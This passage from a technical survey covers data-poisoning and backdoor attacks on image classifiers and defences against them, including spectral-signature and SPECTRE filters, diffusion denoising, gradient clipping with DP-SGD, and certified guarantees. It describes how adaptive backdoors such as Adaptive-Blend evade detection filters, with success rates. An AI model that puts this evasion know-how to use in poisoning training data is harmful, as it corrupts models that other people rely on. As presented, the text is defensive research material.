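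They tested the new filter with 14% of a 500-image training set poisoned. Averaged over four networks, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 66% of the time and gradient matching 48% after filtering with Deep k-NN. The new filter reduced both rates to about 4%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The filter by Yang and colleagues, which drops images with isolated gradients, stopped every attack on the one network compared, but reduced accuracy from 89% to at most 74%.

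At 14%, about 70 poisons outnumbered the 50 clean images of the target's class, a situation in which Aghakhani and colleagues had found that Deep k-NN fails. With fewer poisons, Deep k-NN generally worked in this study too.

De Gaspari and colleagues argue that any successful attack has to move its poisons towards the features of the target's class. Their measurements fit this, since the poisons that overlapped with clean images mostly had no effect on the trained model. Even the gradient-matching poisons landed among the target's class, which *Witches' Brew* had not found. The results probably differ because the network here is fixed, which makes gradients proportional to representations, so matching the gradients tends to align the representations too. The argument is therefore most convincing for transfer learning, the only setting in which the filter works so far. The attacks in these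 tests were not designed to avoid the filter.

*TraceGuard* (2026) provides related evidence from models trained on pairs of images and captions. It measured poisons from five attacks and found that checking how well the image matched the caption was a poor way to detect them. For four of the attacks, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean pairs caught at most 13% of the poisons. But successful poisons differed clearly from clean data on several other features, and the difference grew as the attacks became stronger. This supports the idea that effective poison must differ from clean data in some way, although a defender would still have to know which features to check.

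### Cleaning every image

Hong and colleagues clean every training image instead of searching for poisons. They add random noise to each image, then use a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise) to restore it. The attacker's changes have to be small enough to escape notice, which makes a pixel-norm filter useless but also means the added noise can mask them. The diffusion model then restores a natural-looking picture without the attacker's changes.

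With a noise level σ of 0.1, denoising cut the success of Bullseye Polytope on a fixed network from 100% to zero, and accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 93.3%. When the network was trained from scratch, denoising cut the success of Witches' Brew from 65% to 9%, but accuracy fell from 92.3% to 86.5%. Raising σ to 0.25 reduced the attack's success to 3%, but accuracy fell to 72%, or to 79% if the defender started from a network pretrained on other images.

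Denoising was also less effective when the attacker's limit applied to the total change to an image, which let the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels. In this setting, *Witches' Brew* succeeded 54% of the time against denoising at σ = 0.1, compared with 71% without the defence.

The method has a mathematical guarantee. The defender repeats the whole process many times with fresh noise and takes a majority vote of the resulting models. If a share p of the models agree on a prediction, the vote can't change as long as the attacker's total change to the training set has a length below σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and 99.9% agreement, that limit is 0.77. Altering every value in a single image by 16 steps makes a change of length 3.5, so the guarantee wouldn't cover even one full-strength poison. Hong and colleagues note that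 the attacks fail even at strengths the guarantee doesn't cover, so either the guarantee understates the protection or current attacks are weaker than they could be.

Two other methods clean images in a similar way. *ECLIPSE* (2024) defends against indiscriminate clean-label attacks and trains its diffusion model on a very small set of clean images. It also tests the defence against an attack designed to defeat it, and reports that the defence held up. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) rebuilds each image from a limited set of learned patterns, so few of the attacker's fine adjustments remain. It cut the poisons' success rate to 0–1.64%, with accuracy of 91–95%, and ran 50 times faster than diffusion methods.

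## Backdoored images: when length is not enough and direction is needed

In a backdoor attack, a trigger in an image switches a network's output to a target class. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) added 500 mislabelled images with a trigger to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, trained a network on the data, and compared its representations of the clean and poisoned images. The norms of the two groups overlapped heavily, so a norm filter could have caught the poison only by discarding many clean images too. But the groups separated clearly along a single direction, the one in which the class's representations varied most.

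In one experiment, the attacker labelled images of aeroplanes as birds. Adding these images moved the mean representation of the bird class by 6.2 units but increased its length only from 78.8 to 78.9, because the mean moved almost at right angles to its original direction.

### What a norm filter has to let through

In the earlier example with 10,000 independent features, clean examples have lengths of about 100. If poison makes up 1% of the dataset and all sits at one point 100 units from the centre, it can pass a norm filter and still shift the mean by 1, which is one standard deviation.

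Poison that spreads that length over many features can pass a check on individual features, but a check on the variance in every direction, including directions that combine many features, will detect it. If a share ε of the data sits at distance R from the clean mean, it adds ε(1 − ε)R² to the variance along its own direction. Here it adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 10,000 = 99, which raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 100. In a clean sample of 10,000 examples, the most variable direction would have a variance of about 4 by chance. The poison's direction is therefore easy to find, and along it nearly all the clean examples lie within 4 units of their mean, while the poison is 100 units away.

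Norm filters get worse as the number of features grows. With d features, clean lengths are about √d, so a share ε of poison can shift the mean by about ε√d. The shift stays below one standard deviation only if ε is below 1/√d, which is 1% for 10,000 features and 0.1% for a million. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) gives the same limit for simple outlier removal in general. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) uses distance only in a first pass, to remove points much farther away than √d, and leaves the rest to later steps.

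Checking the variance doesn't stop an attacker completely. They can place the poison only 10 units out in the chosen direction and give it ordinary values in all the others. Its length is about 100.5, and it only doubles the variance, which chance could also do. But it shifts the mean by 0.1 instead of 1. In general, poison that adds no more than one unit of variance can shift the mean by at most about √ε, however many features there are.

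The idea is older than backdoor attacks. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) traces it to research on training linear classifiers with maliciously corrupted data. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) describes a filter that looks for a direction with unusually large variance. If the filter finds one, it uses that direction to choose which points to remove. Otherwise, it keeps the mean unchanged.

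### The spectral-signature filter

Tran and colleagues applied this idea to the representations in a neural network:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each class, compute the representation of every image and subtract the class mean.
3. Find the top singular vector v, which is the direction in which these centred representations vary most.
4. Score each image by the square of its projection on v.
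5. Remove the images with the highest scores from each class. The number removed is 1.5 times the defender's upper limit on the number of poisoned images.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

If the limit is 250 images, the filter removes 375 from every class, whether or not the class contains poison. With ten classes, it removes 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them clean.

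The researchers proved that the method works if the poison's mean is far enough from the clean mean. Let μ_D and μ_W be the mean representations of the clean and poisoned images in a class, let ε be the poison's share of that class, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The condition is

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The means have to be about 11σ apart with 5% poison and about 24σ apart with 1%, so a smaller amount of poison has to lie farther out before the guarantee covers it. Even so, in data with 10,000 features of standard deviation σ, a shift of 11σ would typically change an example's length by less than 1%.

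The proof uses the same variance formula as the worked example. At the required distance, the gap between the means adds about 6σ² to the variance along the line joining them. Neither group has variance above σ² on its own, so the top singular vector v must point roughly along that line. With 5% poison, Chebyshev's inequality implies that no more than 5% of either group can lie over 4.5σ from its own mean. The two means are at least 8.9σ apart along v, so the groups overlap very little. Tran and colleagues say the constants in the condition are somewhat arbitrary.

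They argue that backdoors should produce such a gap because training strengthens any signal that predicts the label. The trigger predicts the target label by itself, so the network's later layers amplify it. The same filter failed when they applied it directly to the pixels, where nothing had amplified the trigger.

The triggers in the experiments were a single coloured pixel or a small X or L shape. With 250 poisoned images, the attack succeeded on between 74% and nearly 100% of test images with the trigger. After filtering and retraining, the success rate in the main runs was within one percentage point of the rate at which a clean network makes the same mistake. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%.

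The filter caught the largest share of poisoned images when the backdoor was most successful. It missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images in the run where the attack had worked 74% of the time, 24 in the run where it had worked 83% of the time, and none in the four runs where it had worked at least 97% of the time. This fits the explanation that training amplifies the trigger. The 57 missed images did little harm, since the attack succeeded only 2% of the time after retraining.

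The condition in the proof seems stricter than necessary. If the experiment with aeroplanes and birds used 500 aeroplanes, the published statistics imply that the two means were about 68 units apart, or roughly four times the standard deviation of the clean birds in their most variable direction, whereas the condition would require about eight times. The filter also worked when the researchers made the clean data more varied by merging cats and dogs into one class of "pets", missing at most six poisoned images in any of those runs.

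Tran and colleagues describe the spectral signature as a property of all known backdoor attacks and call it a barrier to designing new ones. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to stop ordinary training from creating the signature.

### Gradients and rescaled representations

SEVER, one of the defences in the regression tests described earlier, looks for a similar pattern in gradients. Diakonikolas and colleagues reason that outliers can have a large effect on a model only if their gradients are large and systematically point in one direction. SEVER trains a model, computes the gradient for every example and subtracts the mean gradient. It then removes the examples with the largest projections on the top singular vector of these centred gradients, and repeats the process.

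If the clean gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, then with a probability of at least 90%, the true average gradient at SEVER's final model is close to zero, with a size of at most a constant times σ√ε. As in the worked example, the bound depends on √ε and not on the number of features.

The researchers tested SEVER on the Enron emails, using 96 settings of the poisoning algorithm by Koh and colleagues. They compared it with several other filters, including one that differed only in removing the longest centred gradients instead of those with the largest projections. With 1% poison, the highest error under SEVER was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% under the other defences. A model trained on clean data had an error of 3%.

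With 3% poison and two rounds of filtering, SEVER's error reached 13.5%. The model classified some of the poisoned emails correctly at first, so their gradients were zero and SEVER couldn't detect them. Once SEVER had removed other poisoned emails, the model began to misclassify these and their gradients became large. A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4% on the attacks that had caused the problem. This compares well with the 24% error that Koh's team achieved against five other filters. However, Diakonikolas and colleagues used the true poison share to decide how many emails to remove, and a real defender wouldn't know that share.

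The same team also attacked a regression model that predicts how strongly chemical compounds act on a protein. Most of the competing filters did worse than no filter because they mainly removed clean data, which gave the poison more influence, much as TRIM did in the earlier calculation.

Tran and colleagues found that defences of this kind couldn't reliably detect backdoored images. This is probably because a network that has learned the backdoor already predicts the poisoned images' assigned labels, so those images have small gradients.

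The spectral-signature filter can also fail, because the direction of greatest variance may have nothing to do with the poison. Suppose clean representations have a variance of 100 in one direction, perhaps because of differences in background, and 1 in all the others. If 5% of the class is poison, placed 10 units away in another direction, the variance in that direction rises to only 5.75. The filter therefore picks the direction with a variance of 100 and removes images with unusual backgrounds.

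SPECTRE, which Hayase and colleagues introduced in 2021, addresses this by whitening the data, or rescaling it so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. In the example, the variance of 100 becomes 1, so the poison's variance of 5.7 is now the largest. Scaling calculated from all the data would shrink the variance in the poison's direction too, so SPECTRE uses a robust estimate of the covariance, which a small share of outliers can't change much. Researchers have since applied spectral filters to text and code, but most tests still use images.

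### Backdoors that leave less of a trace

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) introduced a clean-label attack in which the trigger never appears in the training data. As in feature collision, the attacker slightly alters images of the target class until their representations are close to those of source-class images with the trigger pasted on. The victim again trains only a new last layer, this time to tell the two classes apart. Averaged over ten pairs of classes, this layer correctly classified 98% of ordinary images but only 44% of source images with the trigger.

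The researchers then applied the spectral-signature filter to the class they knew contained the poison. That class had 900 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the filter removed 135. It caught 55 poisoned images for one pair of classes, 8 for another, and none for the other eight pairs. Removing 135 images at random would have caught about 15. For most pairs, then, the direction of greatest variance reflected natural differences between the clean images.

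This is strong evidence against using the filter in such a setting, but weaker evidence against the original explanation. Saha and colleagues say the filter failed because the target class's poisoned and clean images were close together. Most of the network was also fixed, so training on the poison had little chance to amplify the trigger.

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested latent separability, the assumption that clean and poisoned images form separate groups in the representation of a network trained on both. They confirmed that it held for six existing attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 150 poisoned images. Against these attacks, SPECTRE removed 96% to 100% of the poison and only 0.2% of the clean data. The original spectral-signature filter removed 54% to 98% of the poison and over 4% of the clean data.

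They then designed two attacks to break the assumption without any control over training. Some images with the trigger keep their correct labels, so the network can't learn that the trigger always means the target class. It has to combine the trigger with the rest of the image, which brings the poisoned representations closer to those of ordinary images.

These correctly labelled images also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker uses weak and varied triggers in the training data and a stronger one at test time. In Adaptive-Blend, the trigger is a faint picture laid over the whole image. Each training image gets a random half of the picture's 16 pieces at 15% opacity, and test images get the full picture at 20%. In Adaptive-Patch, each training image gets one of four faint patches, and test images get two of them at full strength.

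| | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence | 76.5% | 97.5% |
| Poison removed by spectral signatures | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Attack success afterwards | 62.0% | 93.1% |
| Poison removed by SPECTRE | 6.9% | 0% |
| Attack success afterwards | 69.0% | 94.8% |

Spectral signatures also removed 4.5% of the clean images, so the filter was only slightly better than chance at finding the poison.

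Adaptive-Blend needs both its correctly labelled images and a trigger that differs between training and testing. Without the correctly labelled images, SPECTRE caught 67% of the poison. When the attacker used the same trigger in training and testing, the attack succeeded only 52% of the time, even without a defence. The correctly labelled images help hide the poison, but they also make the attack less effective. Without a defence, the attack's success rate fell from 89% with none of these images to 76.5% with 150 and 56.5% with 450.

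The adaptive attacks also became much easier to detect when Qi and colleagues increased the number of mislabelled images to about 1,000. Even with 150, the poisoned and clean images had visibly different distributions when the researchers fitted a linear boundary using their knowledge of which images were poisoned. A real defender has to find the difference without that knowledge. Other researchers have made the two groups indistinguishable, but only by assuming that the attacker controls the training process.

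In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, He, Xing and colleagues (2023) found that images typical of their own class tend to end up farthest from the target class after poisoning, so an attacker can also make detection harder by choosing images close to the boundary between the two classes.

### Hats, tennis balls and the need for an assumption

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no method can detect backdoors without assuming something about the data or the attack. A trigger is a feature that predicts a label, and ordinary datasets contain many such features. In one demonstration, they pasted hats on some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged, so every poisoned photograph was a plausible, correctly labelled picture of a cat in a hat. A classifier trained on the data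 was more likely to label other images as cats if they contained a hat.

Natural features can act like planted triggers even when nobody has changed the dataset. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label the whole image "tennis ball". Deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 classifiers. A defender therefore can't tell from the data alone whether someone planted a feature or it occurred naturally.

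Detectors can still be useful, since a defender may be happy to remove any feature that gives outsiders so much control over the output, whatever its origin. But each kind of detector fails when its assumption is false. Spectral filters assume latent separability, which Qi's attacks undermine. Some other defences assume that the trigger is small, so the hat evades them.

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when the training set gains one more such example. An attacker can't easily avoid a strong trigger, because a backdoor works only if a few examples change the output a great deal. If some natural feature is stronger than the trigger, it would make a better backdoor.

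To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 networks per attack, each on a random part of the data, and measured how including each image affected the output on every other image. They then searched for a group of images that strongly supported one another's labels, and removed the images that appeared in such groups most often. The table shows accuracy on test images with the trigger for four of their eight attacks, where higher is better. The poison share is the fraction of the whole dataset that is poisoned.

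| Attack | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% | 19.9% | 31.0% | 20.2% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels, 5% | 12.9% | 13.6% | – | 83.1% |
| Clean labels, 1.5% | 75.6% | 85.4% | 80.7% | 83.7% |
| Clean labels, 5% | 41.9% | 85.6% | 51.2% | 84.8% |

Spectral signatures did badly against mislabelled images, the kind they were designed to catch, perhaps partly because there was more poison. Five per cent of CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images, which would make up about a third of the target class, compared with about 5% to 9% in Tran's tests.

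The new assumption can also fail. In the attack with 5% mislabelled images, the backdoor was so well established that one more poisoned image made no difference, so the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. The researchers fixed this by training each network on 30% of the data instead of 50%, but they had used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to identify the problem. The method also takes an enormous amount of computation, and an earlier defence, which assumes that poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones, did slightly better in six of the eight tests.

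### Testing on harder data

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. Over 73% relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10 for their tests, and most didn't discuss how the defence affects a model when there is no attack. This omission matters for spectral signatures, because the filter removes a fixed share of the data. When Qi and colleagues ran the filter on clean data, it discarded 15% of the images and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%.

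Abad's team also ran more than 3,000 experiments. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, attacks remained effective after filtering with spectral signatures, with an average success rate of 41% when 0.5% of the dataset was poisoned, 80% at 5% and 95% at 20%. The researchers used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that this probably understates how well some defences can work.

The larger poison shares were also far outside the range that the theory covers. If an attacker mislabels 5% of the CIFAR-100 training set as one class, that class gains 2,500 poisoned images, and its 500 clean images become the outliers. A defender could detect this attack by counting the images in each class. The result at 0.5% is more informative, although even there the poison would make up about a third of the target class.

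Detection also varies widely between attacks. *RPP* (2026) reports that spectral signatures caught 93% of the poison from BadNets but only 12% from Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor attack. They also caught more than 80% of the poison from the two adaptive attacks, compared with 10% to 13% in Qi's tests. A larger number of poisoned images might explain the difference, since Qi's team found that this makes the adaptive attacks easier to detect.

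SPECTRE's results have been similarly uneven. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on small synthetic datasets that stand in for much larger ones. SPECTRE separated the poison well on images of house numbers but not on CIFAR-10. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave SPECTRE the poisoned class and the number of poisoned images to look for. It caught an average of 86% of the poison on CIFAR-10 across the attacks they tested, but only about 66% on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

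Their own method, also called SCR, uses 30 verified clean images per class. For every other image, it finds the weighted average of the clean representations in the same class that is closest to that image's representation. It subtracts this average, which removes much of the natural variation, and looks for a direction shared by many of the remaining differences. If the shift in this direction is much larger in one class than in the others, SCR removes the images in that class that lie farthest along it.

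On all three datasets, SCR caught an average of over 99% of the poison and wrongly flagged less than 2% of the clean images. It also caught at least 98% of the poison from Adaptive-Blend, which supports Qi's finding that some difference remains even when earlier filters can't detect it.

The researchers also compared length with direction by scoring images on the length of the remaining difference, with the rest of the method unchanged. Detection fell to 70% on CIFAR-10, 16% on CIFAR-100 and 25% on Tiny ImageNet. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the length-based version also flagged fewer clean images, and a looser threshold would have caught more poison. But it would have to make up a very large difference on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

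Direction alone wasn't enough either, because SCR wrongly flagged between 47% and 63% of the clean images when the researchers skipped the comparison between classes and filtered every class. Clean data also has directions in which many images differ from the verified ones, so a filter that always removes the images farthest along such a direction will discard harmless data. The comparison between classes relies on the attacker having a single target class. An attacker who poisoned most of the classes could make a large shift look normal, and Yang, Huang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work.

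## Clipping gradients during training: the proposal for an attack-agnostic defence

A filter has to decide which examples to remove, and several of those above removed mostly clean ones. Clipping gradients avoids that decision. The defender keeps all the data and limits how far any one example can move the model in a single training step. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, argued that this approach could lead to a defence against every kind of poisoning. (Hong's work on denoising images came later.)

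They reason that most models learn from data only through gradients, so any attack has to change those gradients. They think all poisoning produces gradients that are longer than clean ones and point in a different direction. A defence that reduced both differences, which they call gradient shaping, wouldn't require knowledge of the attacker's goal.

### Dresses, coats and white squares

Hong and colleagues measured gradients on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They looked at two ways poisoning can affect a model.

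In the first, the poison contradicts the clean data. They call this feature collision, using the term more broadly than the attack of that name does. They laid a faint or strong image of a coat over each of 100 pictures of dresses and labelled the results "dress". They added these to 10,800 clean pictures of dresses and coats and trained a linear classifier on the combined set. They also used the 100 poisoned pictures to retrain a small neural network already trained on the clean data.

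In the second, the model learns a new feature from the poison, as in a backdoor much like BadNets. The researchers put a white square in the corner of 1% of the images, labelled them "coat", and retrained the network on these and the clean images.

For each epoch (one pass through the data), they averaged the gradients of the clean examples and, separately, those of the poisoned ones. They then calculated the ratio of the two averages' lengths and their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

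With the coats and dresses, the poisoned gradients were longer than the clean ones throughout training, and the cosine similarity between the two was below zero. The differences became clearer as the overlaid coat became stronger. The length ratio was larger in the retrained network because it had already learned the clean images, so their gradients were small.

The white squares also produced large differences at first, but these faded as the network learned the new feature. By the end, both the ratio and the cosine similarity were close to zero. If the ratio is one length divided by the other, the poisoned gradients were by then much shorter than the clean ones. This fits the finding by Tran and colleagues that gradient-based defences couldn't reliably detect backdoored images. Clipping could have slowed the learning of this backdoor in the early epochs, but later it would have affected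 mainly clean images.

### What the length ratio reflects

It is hard to tell from these averages whether individual poisoned gradients are unusually long. Training settles near a point where the gradients of all the examples add up to zero, so the poisoned gradients cancel the clean ones. With 40 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, the average poisoned gradient points in the opposite direction to the average clean one and is 2.5 times as long. The same would be true of any group of that size, even one picked at random from clean data.

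The figures in the paper match this calculation closely. In later tests with 40% poison, Hong and colleagues measured average ratios of 2.527 for randomly flipped labels and 2.497 for the optimised attack by Steinhardt and colleagues. The ratio seems to reflect mainly the number of poisoned examples, since two such different attacks would be unlikely to produce such similar values if it measured how extreme each example was. A comparison with a random group of clean images would have tested this, but the researchers don't report one.

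In some attacks, individual poisoned gradients may be longer than clean ones. In logistic regression, an example's gradient has length |p − y| × ‖x‖, where y is the label (0 or 1) and p is the predicted probability of class 1. A model usually predicts the true class of an image with a flipped label confidently, so |p − y| is close to 1, whereas for most clean images it is close to 0. But a clean image that the model confidently misclassifies can have a gradient just as long.

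The claim that all attacks share these differences is based on even fewer measurements. In a table of ten earlier studies, the paper marks the difference in length as "high" for nine. The researchers expected these results based on their own FashionMNIST experiments and on how each attack works. They later measured gradients for two of the nine attacks, Steinhardt's and the original feature-collision attack.

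*Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a 2020 survey, describes longer and differently oriented gradients as the main signs of poisoning, without separating what the team had measured from what it expected. The expectation is also doubtful for newer attacks such as the one in *Witches' Brew*, which works better when it doesn't account for gradient length.

### How DP-SGD limits each example

To test gradient shaping, Hong and colleagues used an existing training method called DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Its designers wanted to stop models from revealing whether a particular person's data was in the training set. In its standard form, each training step works as follows:

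1. Pick a small random batch of examples and compute the gradient g of each one separately.
2. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by replacing it with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
4. Divide by the batch size and move the model's weights in the opposite direction.

C is the clipping norm and σ is the noise multiplier. With C = 4 and a batch of 300, no example can contribute more than 4/300, or about 0.013, to the length of the average gradient. The noise is meant to obscure the remaining differences in direction.

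The rule is the same for every example, so the defender needs no trusted data, outlier score or estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. (In federated learning, a server can apply the same rule to a client's whole update.) But if a batch contains n poisoned examples whose gradients point the same way, together they can still contribute nC to the sum.

### Flipped labels and an optimised attack

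The first tests used the linear classifier for dresses and coats. They measured damage as relative accuracy loss, the accuracy lost to poisoning divided by the accuracy of a clean model. For example, a fall from 80% to 72% is a relative loss of 0.1.

With 40 randomly flipped labels for every 100 clean examples, the relative loss was 0.028 without a defence and 0.011 with a clipping norm of 4.0. Smaller clipping norms did no better, and adding noise increased the loss. Clipping therefore prevented more than half of the damage, but the damage was small even without it. An undefended model lost less than 3% of its accuracy at this very high poison share.

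Steinhardt's attack did far more harm, and clipping did not reduce it. Clipping norms between 4.0 and 8.0 brought no improvement. With a norm of 2.0 and 40% poison, the relative loss rose from 0.178 to 0.217. Adding noise didn't help either.

Hong and colleagues attribute the failure to the attack's concentrated poison. Of the 4,320 poisoned examples, 3,970 were copies of a single coat image, and the other 350 were dresses of two types. The classifier fitted these three points first and then adjusted only slightly to the clean data. Throughout training, it classified over 90% of the poison correctly but less than 80% of the clean examples. With flipped labels, it classified more than 80% of the clean examples correctly and less than 30% of the poison.

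This also suggests why tighter clipping made things worse. Once the model fits the poison, many of the long gradients probably come from clean examples that it gets wrong, so clipping shortens the gradients that would correct it. In the extreme case where C is smaller than every gradient's norm, clipping makes all the gradients the same length. The gradients from thousands of identical poisoned examples then add up in one direction, while those from the varied clean examples partly cancel one another.

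The researchers call this attack strong but unrealistic. A person who looked at the data would notice thousands of copies of one coat. But Koh and colleagues had pointed out that an attacker could disguise the copies with a little noise, so a defence against all poisoning would have to deal with concentrated poison.

Li and colleagues later tested gradient shaping against indiscriminate attacks. They found that it took little compute but became much less effective as the attacker added more poisoned data.

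### One poison or several

Clipping did much better against an attacker with a single poisoned example. In these tests, the attacker used feature collision to make a trained model misclassify one chosen input after retraining. The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the model's weights, could try up to 100 starting examples for each target, and succeeded if the model misclassified the target in any epoch.

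On Purchase-100, a set of customer records in 100 classes, a clipping norm of 0.1 cut the attack's success against a linear model from 46.6% to 9.3%, with a relative accuracy loss below 0.1. On FashionMNIST, a norm of 1.0 cut success to 1.3%, with a relative accuracy loss of 0.04, and a norm of 2.0 with a noise multiplier of 0.8 stopped the attack completely.

On CIFAR-10, clipping gradients to a norm of 0.1 reduced the attack's success rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost 48% of its accuracy. Adding noise with a multiplier of 0.4 left the success rate about the same and, oddly, reduced the accuracy loss to 15%.

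An attacker who could add several poisons got around clipping easily. On Purchase-100, the success rate against the linear model stayed above 94% at every clipping norm tested. Lowering the norm from 8.0 to 0.1 increased the average number of poisons needed from 1.08 to 5.43, which is still only about 0.05% of the 10,000 training records.

Hong and colleagues explain that a single poison appears at most once in a batch, but several poisons can appear together, and their clipped gradients can still add up to a large enough update. Noise is harder for the attacker to overcome, but it also reduces the model's accuracy. With a clipping norm of 4.0 and a noise multiplier of 0.4, the attack success rate against the linear model fell to 7.1%, and a successful attack took 27.5 poisons on average. The defended model had lost about three quarters of its accuracy (a relative loss of 0.748) before any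 attack.

Part of the problem is that DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise throughout training, although clean gradients shrink as the model learns. The researchers suggest, as future work, scaling the noise to the average gradient length in the previous epoch, which would give up the privacy guarantee.

They also tested a defender who uses DP training in only one of two stages. The table shows results for the linear model on Purchase-100, with a clipping norm of 4.0 and a noise multiplier of 0.01. The poison is present only during retraining.

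| First training | Retraining | Success with one poison | Success with several | Average number needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 46.6% | 100% | 1.79 |
| Ordinary | DP | 17.8% | 61.6% | 2.47 |
| DP | Ordinary | 16.7% | 100% | 3.47 |

In the last row, the poisoned gradient is not clipped, yet the attack with one poison is about as unsuccessful as in the row above. So at least some of the protection comes from the model that DP training produces rather than from limiting the poisoned gradient. In a small two-dimensional demonstration, a model trained this way made more confident predictions near its decision boundary, which may make it harder to move a single target across that boundary.

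### Guarantees from clipping and noise

The strongest argument for DP-SGD is that differential privacy limits what any poison can do, whether or not the poisoned gradients are long. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) had already shown this in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*. A training method is differentially private if changing one training example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^γ, where γ is the privacy parameter (usually written ε, which here denotes the poison share). Changing k examples, one after another, can then multiply the probability by at most e^(kγ).

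Suppose γ is 0.1 and training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a model that does what the attacker wants. Ten poisoned examples can raise that chance to at most 2.7%, whatever they look like. With 47 examples, the limit exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer constrains the attacker. DP-SGD's guarantee is weaker because it satisfies a definition that allows a small extra probability δ.

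Ma and colleagues confirmed the decline in experiments on two other private training methods. Their attacks worked when enough examples were poisoned, although this took more examples than the theory required. The theorem is little help with the results in the previous sections, because many of those settings add too little noise for γ to be small.

Later papers calculated guarantees for individual predictions. *Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) based its guarantees on the noise and random sampling in DP-SGD. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena and colleagues, 2026) found that this analysis had not fully accounted for how the effects of several poisoned examples add up. It corrected the analysis and derived tighter guarantees of its own.

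Each prediction comes from a majority vote of many models, as with the guarantee for denoised images. The new guarantee covers an attacker who adds or removes up to R training examples. The CIFAR-10 models started from a pretrained network and trained for eight epochs with a clipping norm of 1, a noise multiplier σ of 3 and batches of about 128 images. That makes T = 3,125 steps, and each image has a probability s = 128/50,000 of being in a given batch.

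Saxena and colleagues observe that, at these settings, random sampling has nearly the same effect as increasing the noise from σ to σ/s. If a share p of the models agree on a prediction, the vote is then safe as long as

R < (σ/s) × Φ⁻¹(p) / √T

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. Here the limit is about 21 × Φ⁻¹(p). It comes to 26 images if 90% of the models agree and 64 if 99.9% agree, ignoring the uncertainty in estimating p. Even the larger number is only 0.13% of the training set. Longer training lowers the limit, because the poison gets more chances to influence the model.

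To obtain these guarantees, the defender has to train many models, and the noise can reduce accuracy. Hong and colleagues note that a very small clipping norm C destroys information in the clean gradients, while a larger one requires more noise for the same privacy. The harm may also be uneven, because clipping mainly affects examples that are difficult for the model. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes a possible alternative, in which data augmentation (altering or mixing training examples) strengthens the privacy guarantee without reducing accuracy.

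### Guarantees without noise

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) uses clipping without noise. The method calculates a range for each weight that includes every value the weight could reach under any permitted poisoning. If poisoned examples are unrestricted, their gradients could be arbitrarily large, which would make the ranges infinite. The method therefore clips each entry of each gradient to between −κ and κ, so n poisoned examples can contribute at most nκ to the summed gradient for any one weight.

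For example, if an attacker replaces 10 examples in a batch of 1,000 and κ is 0.1, the new examples can contribute at most 0.001 to the average gradient for each weight. Losing the 10 clean examples can change the average by up to another 0.001. The calculation for the next step has to allow for every model within the resulting ranges, so the ranges widen as training continues. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can't change the order of the data or the model's starting weights.

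Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on retinal scans by retraining the last layer of a network on batches of 6,000, half of them from a class that the attacker might have poisoned. The attacker could make only limited changes and could not replace scans with arbitrary ones. When the attacker could only change labels, it took at least 600 wrong labels per batch to bring the guaranteed accuracy down to that of the network before retraining. Changing about 500 images by slightly more than 0.02 per pixel had the same effect when the attacker could only alter images. Choosing κ also meant trading guaranteed accuracy against accuracy on clean data.

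On MNIST with flipped labels, an older method that doesn't clip gradients gave stronger guarantees than the new method in every case tested. The older method splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. With 3,000 models, it took about 20 hours, whereas the new method took a few seconds.

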